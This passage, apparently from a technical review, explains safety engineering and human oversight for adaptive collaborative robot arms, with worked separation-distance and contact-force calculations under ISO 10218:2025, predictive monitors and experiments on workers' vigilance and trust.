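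Many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than component failures. Stefanakos and colleagues also identified seven user errors that could occur at several stages, including forgetting a step, misreading the robot's status, acting too early or too late, and trusting the automation too much. Both radiographers' and patients' errors were concentrated in the stages of determining the patient's posture and positioning the arms. At those stages, the robot may treat the patient as still or ready when the patient is neither.

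The analysis added seven requirements to the original 19, and the researchers tightened many of the original ones. The robot now has to wait for the patient to settle after a change of posture and check the conditions again after an interruption. The original design required it to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second, but that limit now applies only after all the safety conditions are met.

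Experts foresaw these hazards in a design, and the number of hazards depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the procedure. A patient might meet MammoBot once every three years, while a factory worker beside an arm every day would have time to learn how it behaves and develop shortcuts. If the same remedy were used at the gearbox station, the arm would hold the cover back until the worker had confirmed the gears and moved both hands away. This would avoid the wrong prediction in the late-delivery example, but it would also restore much of the waiting that anticipation could save.

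Evidence from industry is thinner. The functional-safety company exida hosts a summary of an STPA of an automated vehicle that carries heavy loads beside warehouse workers. The analysis identified hazards from human-robot interaction, weak control structures and incorrect process models. It also counted reduced usability and reduced operator trust as losses, which an assessment of injuries alone would leave out. The summary reports types of hazard but no numbers, so it doesn't show how many hazards a conventional analysis would have missed.

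Researchers at the University of York applied STPA to a generic cobot and found unsafe actions that did not involve contact. One was failing to train an operator, who might then not recognise the robot's signals or the safe areas. This could happen if nobody noticed that training was needed, for instance when a new worker arrived. The same could happen at the gearbox station after a software update, since even an experienced worker would be unfamiliar with the arm's changed behaviour.

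### Design principles for robots that change

Besides finding hazards, somebody has to design the work, and sociotechnical systems theory offers guidance on this. It grew out of studies in the 1950s in which new technology had reduced job satisfaction and productivity. Its central principle, joint optimisation, is that designers should develop the social side of work, such as skills, roles and relationships, together with the technical side.

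Ang, Sankaran and Liu (2025), in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory*, argue that the older principles assumed the machine stayed much the same during use and people adapted to it. If a robot also learns from people, its abilities and the logic behind its actions can change during use, and the team may develop behaviour that nobody designed. *Dynamical and Complex Behaviors in Human-Machine Co-Adaptive Systems* had already proposed designing for adaptation on both sides in remotely operated robots. Ang and colleagues extend this idea to the wider organisation of work.

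Their framework contains 34 principles in seven themes. They adapted 26 from earlier research and added eight: adaptive autonomy, agility, cognitive workload, collaborative sensemaking, ethical considerations, transparency and explainability, trustworthiness, and unpredictability management. Collaborative sensemaking means that people and robots need to maintain a shared understanding of their tasks and roles. Unpredictability management includes ways for people to monitor and override the robot, and for the system to learn from unexpected outcomes.

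Some of the older principles fit the gearbox example at least as well as the new ones. One is variance control, which means dealing with a deviation as close as possible to where it begins. At the station, this could mean telling the worker when the shafts will arrive, before the worker, the arm and the software all react separately. Another is minimal critical specification, which means fixing only what is essential. The designer might require the worker to check the gears before any cover goes on, but let the worker choose the order of the other steps.

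The framework's principles can also conflict. Adaptive autonomy lets the robot's independence vary with the task, the circumstances and people's preferences. This could relieve an overloaded worker, but the worker also has to notice each change in who decides what. Designers may therefore have to limit adaptive autonomy to achieve the transparency and low mental workload that the framework also recommends. The framework does not provide a rule for making this trade-off.

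Ang and colleagues derived the principles from expert judgement. The evaluation team, which included the authors, had experience in sociotechnical design and robotics and had observed the design of human-robot teams for three years. Its members reviewed the literature, assessed each principle individually, debated the results face to face and revised them over several sessions. They did not compare workplaces that followed the principles with workplaces that didn't, and they say the principles need extensive practical testing.

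In a small test, researchers could delay the same deliveries at two otherwise identical gearbox stations and warn the worker of the new arrival time at only one. They could then count the arm's wrong predictions and how many gearboxes it took each station to recover. Repeating the test after several weeks would show whether the warning still helped once the worker and the arm had adapted to each other.

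## How is a person kept safe when the robot's movements are not fixed in advance?

An engineer cannot test every movement of an arm that chooses its movements during the shift. Usually, the adaptive software plans each movement, and a separate, much simpler control system, the safety layer, can slow or stop the arm. At the gearbox station, the software might plan to fetch a cover at 1 metre per second. The safety layer measures the arm's speed and the distance to the nearest person, and it slows or stops the arm if it is too fast for that distance, regardless of why the arm is moving. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe a version in which observer systems outside the robot do the measuring.

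### What the safety layer guarantees

Engineers often express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Demonstrating this would be very hard for a learned policy that turns camera images into movements, but much easier for a short program that compares a distance with a limit.

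The arm is guaranteed to stop in time, whatever movement the adaptive software proposes, as long as the sensors detect the person, the person approaches no faster than the engineer assumed, and the brakes perform as they did in tests. An engineer can check these conditions without understanding how the software chooses its movements.

A performance level does not show that the settings are right. A very reliable scanner with too small a detection field will stop the arm too late every time. The safety layer also can't stop a part from slipping out of the gripper, or keep a blade from cutting a worker who brushes against a stationary arm.

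Commercial products already use this design. Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises an arm that works without a fence, moves at up to 10 metres per second and slows for nearby people and objects. The company says that all the arm's safety functions are certified to level d. The certificate covers the arm under Part 1 of ISO 10218, so a buyer still has to assess the application.

### Calculating the separation distance

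Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it halts before a person can reach it. The calculation assumes that the person starts walking towards the arm at the worst moment and keeps walking until it has stopped. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms, which in slightly shortened form are:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

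Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to brake. B is the braking distance, which is ½ v_r T_s if the robot slows at a constant rate. C allows for how far a hand or other body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, and 0.15 seconds from 0.5 metres per second.

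| Contribution | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Arm's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.04 m |
| Allowances for intrusion and measurement | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.09 m** | **0.69 m** |

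The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance in both cases. Slowing the arm helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach.

An engineer can also turn the formula round to find the highest speed the arm may have at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses separation monitoring in this form, as a cap on speed. With a for the arm's deceleration (3.33 metres per second squared in the example) and A for the combined allowances, the cap is:

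v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT_r − v_h

The cap on the robot's speed falls to zero when the person is 0.36 metres away. This distance is the sum of the allowances and how far the person moves during the reaction time. An arm that relied on this method alone therefore could not fit a cover while the worker's hands were at the housing. Close joint work needs either a pause or a method that permits contact.

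Many installations use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at its normal speed while both are clear, slows linearly as someone approaches through the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the fields in the worked example ended at 0.36 and 1.09 metres, the arm would run at about 0.45 metres per second when the person was 0.69 metres away, slightly below the calculated limit of 0.5. The linear rule keeps the speed below the calculated limit at every distance between the two boundaries, so it makes the arm slightly slower than necessary without reducing safety.

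The calculation also has to hold on the real arm. In COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the engineer measures the gap left between the arm and a person, or a stand-in object, after the arm has fully stopped. The result can vary with the obstacle, the arm and the sensor, so the protocol requires a value for each test. For an adaptive arm, the tests need to include the most awkward posture, highest speed and heaviest load that the software is allowed to choose, even if it rarely chooses them together.

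### Does the calculation match current standards?

The separation formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 to supplement its robot standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method for calculating the distance is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Recent research papers still often cite the 2016 specification.

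The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on how far to place safeguards from a machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's values as 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, also applies the walking speed to three-dimensional detection zones and cites the standard's German edition of October 2025, so the 1.6 figure is current. If a fast reach is the main danger, the distances in the worked example rise from 1.09 to 1.25 metres and from 0.69 to 0.79 metres.

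ISO (2024) revised ISO 13855 and added a way to calculate dynamic separation distances for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown. According to Drives and Controls, the basic formula is S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where K is the approach speed, T is the overall response time, DDS is the distance a person can reach past the protective device, and Z is a supplement for other factors. The formula has no separate term for the robot's travel. This makes sense if the hazard zone already includes everywhere the arm can go, but a distance measured from the moving arm has to include the arm's travel, as in the longer formula.

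Assuming that people move slowly can make a robot look more compatible with close work than it is. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, and calculates a separation distance of about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, with the other values unchanged, the distance would be about 0.53 metres. The study then adds up the time the robot spent closer to the person than its calculated distance, so the distance is a measure for judging the controller, not a limit the controller always enforces.

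### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting allows contact between the robot and a person, within limits that depend on which part of the body the arm hits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* explains the method in terms of energy. A body region behaves roughly like a spring with stiffness k. If F is the highest permitted force, the spring can absorb F²/2k of energy before the force reaches F.

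The energy of the collision depends on the effective masses of the robot (m_r) and the body region (m_h). Effective mass is the mass that resists a change of speed at the point of contact, so for a robot it depends on the arm's posture and load. The two masses combine into a single value μ, and setting the energy of the collision equal to the limit gives the highest permitted speed:

1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

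v_max = F / √(μk)

Suppose the gearbox arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, and a heavier housing raises it to 15. The values for the body in this table are illustrative and not taken from the standard. The force limit is 200 newtons in both rows.

| Body region | Effective mass | Stiffness | Highest speed, 10 kg arm | Highest speed, 15 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.97 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
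| Trunk | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.45 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

The heavier housing lowers the limit for the trunk by about 14% but barely changes the limit for the hand, because a hand is so light that the arm pushes it aside with either housing. Someone who assessed only the risk to the worker's hands could miss this reduction.

The formula covers transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps the body part, such as a hand between a cover and the housing, and can keep pressing after the first impact. ISO 10218-2 requires an assessment of both kinds of contact. Its Annex M gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. Hartmann and colleagues describe the annex as informative but essential for setting the limits. Contact with the face or head needs a separate assessment.

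A new tool can invalidate an assessment even if it weighs the same as the old one, because pressure depends on contact area as well as force. A force of 100 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres produces 20 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on an edge with a tenth of that area produces ten times the pressure. Rounded edges and soft coverings help by spreading the force over a larger area.

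A heavier part can also lengthen the separation distance. If it increased the braking time in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the distance would grow from 1.09 to 1.30 metres.

These effects matter more for an adaptive arm because the software may choose the part, the tool and the route. The 2025 standard requires engineers to measure contact forces and pressures, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the choice of critical measurement points depends on the engineer's experience. An arm that can approach the housing from many directions has far more of these points than an arm with a fixed program. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulation to find the worst points. This could reduce the number of physical tests but would need a reliable model of the arm. A simpler remedy is to restrict the arm to a few tools, a maximum load and a small part of the bench, then measure the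 forces and pressures for the worst combination.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The previous edition of ISO 10218 dates from 2011, before collaborative arms were common in factories. It listed the methods of collaboration but gave little guidance on implementing them, so engineers had to use it alongside ISO/TS 15066. Part 2 of the new edition incorporates most of that specification. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and made implied requirements explicit.

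The most useful change for adaptive robots is a detailed list of safety functions. Some limit the robot's speed or the space it can enter, and others limit its stopping time or distance. A monitored standstill checks that a stopped robot stays still. The manufacturer must document the reliability and response time of each function. If a robot has no function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must measure its stopping performance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. An engineer needs this information to calculate a separation distance for an arm whose next movement is unknown.

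The new edition also sorts robots into two classes. In Class I, the moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are Class II. Safety functions generally need performance level b for Class I and level d for Class II. The arm in the worked example is Class II even at half speed. Class I could make small, slow robots cheaper to build, but many jobs need more speed or force than it allows.

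The cybersecurity requirements are also new. Someone who gained access to the robot over a network might switch off a safety function or change its limits, so manufacturers and integrators have to assess such threats and protect against them. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, notes that the requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety.

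The changes that Hartmann and colleagues describe include no requirement specific to learned behaviour. The standard seems to deal with it indirectly, by requiring reliable limits regardless of which software generates the movement. A learned policy can operate within those limits but should not be able to alter them. The standard also requires protection against unauthorized changes to safety settings, and a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings that shows whether they have changed.

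Some robots adapt their safety distance to the worker, as the recycling robot did. It kept a shorter distance of 0.70 metres from workers with high trust, which would be safe for the arm in the worked example only up to about half a metre per second. Trusting a robot does not make a person stop sooner, so the shorter distance has to be sufficient at the arm's highest permitted speed, and somebody has to validate both the distance and the speed. Any extra distance for less trusting workers can then be a matter of comfort.

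Under the indirect approach, a software update might leave every safety setting unchanged yet make the arm carry heavier parts over the worker's side of the bench. An unchanged checksum would not reveal this. Part 2 lists changes to the application and software integration among 22 tasks that an assessment has to consider, so an engineer has grounds to assess such an update. But the engineer has to know that the policy's behaviour has changed, which may be hard to see from the outside.

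Countries adopt the standard through their own standards bodies. The United States and Canada adopted the old edition as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434. In February 2025, The Robot Report expected new versions of both that year. The American version is now ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which is listed among the topics of *Q&A* (Mattalian, 2026), an interview with an official of A3, the American automation trade association.

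### Predictive monitors and false stops

A safety layer that stops the arm too often may make the station pointless. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) compared a standard separation module with two predictive monitors, using a UR10e arm that moved parts between fixed positions near a person. The standard module treated the person as always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With its settings, the arm could move towards the person at 1 metre per second only when they were at least about 1.5 metres apart, and it had to stand still when they were within half a metre of each other.

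The predictive monitors used the person's measured speed and acceleration instead. They calculated the smallest gap that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop at that moment, then subtracted the required minimum of 0.25 metres. The result is the safety margin, h. A rule called a control barrier function limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

In one of the monitors, the researchers set γ to 9.65 per second, so a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink by at most 97 centimetres per second, and a margin of 2 centimetres by at most 19. Once the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows gradually as its margin shrinks, instead of running at full speed and then halting.

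The researchers ran each version for 15,000 seconds in simulation, using the same recordings of human movement:

| Version | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard module, which slows or stops on a fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Predictive monitor that can leave the path freely | 994 | 62.91% |
| Predictive monitor that slows and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The second version was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its targets and its evasive movements entered the operator's workspace. A safety layer can therefore make the robot harder to anticipate. The third version was somewhat slower but stayed much closer to the planned path, which should also help a worker who knows that path anticipate the robot's movements.

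Part of the improvement from 41 laps to 789 probably comes from giving up protection against sudden movement. The standard module already allows for a person who stands still and then lunges, while a predictive monitor has to detect the lunge first. In a test on the real arm, the margin sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person. The arm was already braking or beginning to move away, but it could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the required minimum distance, which would reduce the gain. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety is therefore too strong for people who move in ways the model did not predict.

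The software is also still a research prototype. It ran in Python on a desktop processor and recalculated the movement 500 times a second. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, it found no answer in time and reused the previous command. Each miss lasts only two thousandths of a second and is unlikely to hurt anybody, but an assessor would need to know what happens if several occur together.

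Parma and colleagues measured lost production but did not count false stops, those made when the person was in no danger. Even a rare error can cause many of these. If a camera checks for people 30 times a second and wrongly reports someone too close once in 100,000 readings, it would cause about nine false stops in an eight-hour shift.

Requiring three such readings in a row would remove most of these stops if the errors were independent, but it would add about 0.07 seconds to the reaction time. Because the person and the arm would both keep moving during that time, the separation distance in the worked example would have to increase from 1.09 to about 1.26 metres. The arm would then have to slow more often for people who really were nearby. Requiring repeated readings also does little against persistent errors, such as a reflection that the camera detects as a person.

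Designers of monitors that rate danger continuously face a similar choice. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* describes a rating with a setting that controls how sharply it responds to small changes in distance. A more sensitive setting makes the monitor react earlier, but it could also react to harmless movements. The distance at which the rating reaches its maximum must be at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time. In the worked example, that minimum would be 0.4 metres, far less than the 1.09 metres at which the arm has to start stopping for an approaching person. Such a rating may be useful for planning, but a station would still need separation monitoring underneath it.

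Redesigning the zones can also reduce unnecessary slowing. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses a camera to map where people stand, proposes a new set of zones and speeds, and compares it with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. If workers often pass through one corner of the warning field, for example, it might help to move the arm's work away from that corner. The map records only past behaviour, so the protective distance still has to cover a person who walks somewhere new.

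Lost laps are much easier to measure than injuries, and these comparisons include no injury rates. Accident records could test safety more directly, but only if they were detailed enough. A report that an arm struck a worker does not show whether adaptation was involved. An investigator would need to know what the arm had been doing, whether it had just changed its plan, and which safety functions were active with which limits. Without that information, a fall in injuries after a factory introduced adaptive arms might simply mean that the new arms were slower.

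### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of these methods assume that stopping the robot makes people safer. That is usually true of an arm bolted to a bench, which can lock its joints when it loses power. But a humanoid on two legs has to keep correcting its balance, so it may fall on someone nearby if the safety layer cuts the power.

The alternative is to keep the power on while the robot comes to a stable position, but the safety layer then depends on complex balancing software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that the stopping time varies with the balancing policy and the phase of the robot's step. The usual design, in which adaptive software proposes movements and a simple layer can always stop them, therefore no longer works.

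Walking also increases the separation distance. Suppose that a humanoid needs one second to stop and is walking at 0.5 metres per second towards a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. If a person approaches from the other side at 1.6 metres per second and the robot keeps its full speed until it stops, the gap between them shrinks by 2.1 metres in that second. The curtain would therefore have to be at least 2.1 metres from the robot, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. The study restricts the robot's route and speed to limit this distance. It treats the result as a worst-case value based on measured stopping times and does not claim certification for the complete robot.

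ISO 10218 does not fill this gap, because its scope excludes the hazards of mobility. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that this category includes two- and four-legged robots and other balancing machines, because experts struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid. The project received formal approval in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They plan to publish the standard around May 2028.

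Manufacturers therefore have to design balancing robots for factories before they know the final requirements. Until those requirements are settled, keeping people behind a light curtain, as in the humanoid study, is a sensible precaution, but it removes the shared workspace that makes an application collaborative.

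## What can people oversee, and at what point can they intervene?

A separation monitor can stop an arm without anyone watching, but people have to judge whether the arm has chosen a sensible task, whether an update has made it worse, and whether the station needs an adaptive arm. Oversight is people's ability and authority to monitor a robot, understand it, correct it, stop it and approve changes to it. Ability and authority are of little use without each other. A worker may see that the arm is fetching the wrong cover but have no way to stop it, while a manager who could withdraw an update may never hear about the wrong guesses it causes.

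What a person can do depends mainly on how much time there is to do it. At the gearbox station, oversight could be divided like this:

| Decision and timescale | Who can act | What they need to see | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement (milliseconds) | Safety functions, within limits an engineer sets beforehand | For the engineer, the measured stopping performance and contact forces | The engineer sets and locks the limits, and the worker can stop the arm at any time |
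| Task choice (seconds to minutes) | The worker at the bench | The arm's next task, its current mode and the time left to object | To refuse, delay or take over a task |
| Learned behaviour (days or longer) | An engineer, with the workers who use the arm | What changed, the test results, and records of wrong guesses and refusals | To approve, reject or reverse an update |
| Use of the robot at all (before purchase and at regular reviews) | Managers, safety specialists and the affected workers | Incidents, output, workload and a comparison with a simpler robot | To restrict the robot to fewer tasks or remove it |

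Workers who have the authority to stop a robot may be reluctant to use it. If they lose a bonus or have to call a supervisor after every stop, they will probably tolerate a lot of odd behaviour from the robot before pressing the stop button.

### What a veto can protect

Suppose the arm sets off in the wrong direction at 0.5 metres per second, and the worker takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to notice and press stop. The arm travels 0.5 to 0.75 metres in that time, then about 4 centimetres more while braking, based on the figures used earlier for automatic stopping distances. Many movements across a bench are shorter than that. A worker who expects trouble and already has a thumb on the button might respond in half a second, but the arm would still travel 25 centimetres before braking, and the worker can't assemble gears while keeping a thumb on the button.

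*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) breaks part of this delay down. It treats the decision to press the button as a problem of signal detection, with four possible outcomes: stopping a real threat, leaving a safe movement alone, missing a threat, and stopping a safe movement by mistake. It estimates the time to reach the button from Fitts' law, which in its usual form is:

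T = a + b log₂(2D / W)

D is the distance to the button, W is the button's width, and a and b are constants measured in experiments. Halving the distance or doubling the width saves b seconds. If b is 0.1, the arm in the example travels 5 centimetres less, so a better-placed button helps only a little. In a pilot experiment with nine men, the distance the arm moved before they stopped it increased linearly with the arm's speed, as it would if their reaction time stayed about the same.

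A veto can prevent an action only if the warning lasts long enough:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to stop

Noticing the warning is often the longest part of an intervention. Suppose a projector marks the arm's next destination three seconds before the arm moves, and the worker looks up from the gears once every five seconds. If the worker needs 1.5 seconds to respond after seeing the mark, the glance has to fall within the first 1.5 seconds of the warning, which has a 30% chance of happening (1.5 / 5). A short tone could improve that chance.

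A person can therefore veto slow decisions, such as whether to install an update, and choices that the arm announces early and can still reverse, such as fetching a different part, taking over a step or changing who leads. A veto cannot reliably protect a hand from a movement that has already begun, or prevent a change of plan that takes effect within a second, so directability requires enough lead time as well as a button. Workers also cannot veto a change they cannot see, such as a slightly lower threshold for inferring that the gears are in place.

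Under Leonardo's rule that silence means agreement, a worker who is looking at the gears approves everything. Requiring confirmation makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as pressing in a bearing.

### Why people miss what they are supposed to catch

Even with enough warning, people are poor at watching for rare events, and they tend to get worse the longer they watch. The size of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, varies with the task, the person's experience and the feedback they get. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) says that researchers still lack a clear theory of it, and that the most popular explanation, that people use up a limited mental resource, is vague. Designers therefore can't calculate from theory how long someone can safely watch a robot arm.

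Rare errors also make it harder to decide when to stop the robot. Suppose one arm movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and a watcher mistakenly stops one harmless movement in 200. The watcher then makes about 50 unnecessary stops for each dangerous movement. Colleagues will complain about these stops, and the easiest way to make fewer of them is to wait longer before pressing the stop button.

The person overseeing the robot at the bench also has their own work to do. In *May I Have Your Attention!* (2024), 16 people assembled wire harnesses with a cobot while doing a test in which they had to respond to some signals and ignore others. The results suggest that the extra task lengthened the assembly cycle and may have increased errors. Asking the gearbox worker to supervise the arm as well would probably have a similar effect.

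A person who has stopped following the work may also lose situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening, why it matters and what is likely to happen next. The worker may notice the arm stop with a cover in its gripper but not know whether the robot fitted the previous one. The worker can press stop with little of this understanding, but would need much more of it to take over the job.

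How closely people watch a robot also depends on their trust in it, which is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than the robot's performance justifies. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) links too little trust to underuse of the robot and overloaded operators, and too much trust to collisions and damaged equipment. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people building pyramids with a robot trusted it more when their mental load was high. This is worrying because people under heavy load have the least attention to spare for checking the robot. But the rewards for performance were also much higher in those tasks, so mental load may not fully explain the result.

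### Two experiments on checking a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people check less carefully after a robot has checked first. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. In the control condition, people worked alone. In the other condition, people received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

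People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people who worked after the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If a factory required a worker to open each image and tick a box, the record would therefore be weaker evidence of oversight than it seems, because it would show only that the worker had looked.

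The check was still useful. The robot found 19 of the 24 defects in the last block, and people found another 3.3, for a total of 22.3. If people had checked as well as they did alone, the total would have been 23.2. (Both totals assume that nobody removed a correct mark.) The loss is modest, but a company that combined the robot's accuracy with that of a person working alone would overestimate the team's accuracy.

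Legler and Bullinger (2025), in *How to achieve human-centered automation*, studied more physical oversight. Forty-eight people worked with a large industrial robot that held a car's front axle carrier. Each person adjusted the part's height with a hand gesture and then attached eight strips of tape. In some rounds, a hidden experimenter made the arm move jerkily in the wrong direction for about ten seconds. Participants had been told to stop and return to a safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal.

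Half of the participants had coloured lights on the robot and a screen that showed its state and explained failures. The others had neither. Legler and Bullinger counted a failure as disregarded if someone started attaching tape so early that the arm must still have been moving:

| Group | Disregarded in the first cycle | Disregarded in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Without lights or screen | 47% | 42% |
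| With lights and screen | 5% | 3% |

The display lowered trust in the robot, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In the group with the display, trust fell from 4.7 out of 7 after practice to 3.7 in one of the conditions with failures. In the group without it, trust stayed high even after failures. The lower trust was an improvement because the robot was malfunctioning. A company that judges displays by whether they increase workers' trust in the robot could therefore reject one that works.

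Legler and Bullinger interpret the disregarded failures as a sign of too much trust. That is plausible, but participants without the display may also have mistaken the jerks for ordinary trouble with gesture control, since nothing indicated a failure. They had also been told that faster assembly would earn them more money, an incentive real workers may share. Either way, telling people that a failure had occurred made a large difference. Legler and Bullinger also suggest simulating safe failures so that workers adjust their trust before a real one occurs.

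### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments are about noticing a failure. Once the automation has broken down, people also have to do the work themselves. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments from several fields to see how well people perform in that situation at different degrees of automation.

They divided automation into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine covers later stages or does more within a stage. The studies used very different measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when two rankings are exactly opposite to 1 when they agree completely. They then averaged the results:

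| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation tended to help during routine operation and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The results for workload were mixed and fell just short of statistical significance.

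The trade-off was much steeper in six studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. An adaptive arm that picks its next task is choosing actions, whereas a screen that shows the worker which parts have arrived only provides information. The −0.90 deserves caution because the study-by-study results indicate that only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown. In addition, most of the 18 studies tested students, and tau is based on rankings, so it does not show how large a loss was.

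Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people controlling a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. Of the experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis, this one had the clearest pattern for normal operation: more automation improved performance and reduced workload but worsened situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the general conclusion in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator and, as their title indicates, did not find the degree-of-automation trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can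 be used to predict performance in a complex system, because the system's behaviour emerges from many interactions.

For a gearbox station, the trade-off is better treated as a possible risk than as a prediction. An experienced assembler may recover from a failed arm much better than a student recovers from a failed program. But an assembler who has let the arm choose the order of work for a year may no longer know the reasons for that order. The simplest precautions are to have the worker keep making some of the choices, such as picking between two tasks the arm proposes, and to run the station without the arm from time to time. Running it without the arm would also show how much the worker has forgotten.

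### Should the machine or the person change the division of control?

A robot that never changes its share of the work avoids some surprises but may leave the worker overloaded one hour and idle the next. *What to Automate* (2013) argues that many of automation's unexpected problems arise because designers fix its type and level in advance. The two main flexible alternatives are adaptive automation, in which the machine changes the division of work, and adaptable automation, in which the person does.

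The best argument for adaptive automation is that an overloaded person has no time to manage the robot and may not notice that help is needed. The 2025 review *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers* describes cobots that estimate workers' mental states from signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and gaze. The reviewed studies reported improvements in fluency, mental workload and performance when these robots changed their speed or reallocated tasks. Natarajan and colleagues found that people trusted a simulated robot more when it adapted to their willingness to comply. But people could also oppose the robot's interventions, which gave them some of the control that adaptable automation provides.

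With adaptable automation, workers know about a change because they made it. They are less likely to mistake the robot arm's mode, and they can use information its sensors don't capture, such as a strange noise from a bearing. But they have to make an extra decision when they may already be busy. They may also keep a task too long out of pride, or hand over too much because it is convenient.

Adaptive automation is weakest where its estimates are unreliable. Suppose the worker is overloaded while working on 10 of every 100 gearboxes. The software detects eight of these cases but also reports overload in 20% of the other 90, which adds 18 false reports. If the arm takes over a task after every report, it does so 26 times, but only eight are needed. The arm would then disrupt the worker more often than it helped, even with a detector that sounds fairly accurate.

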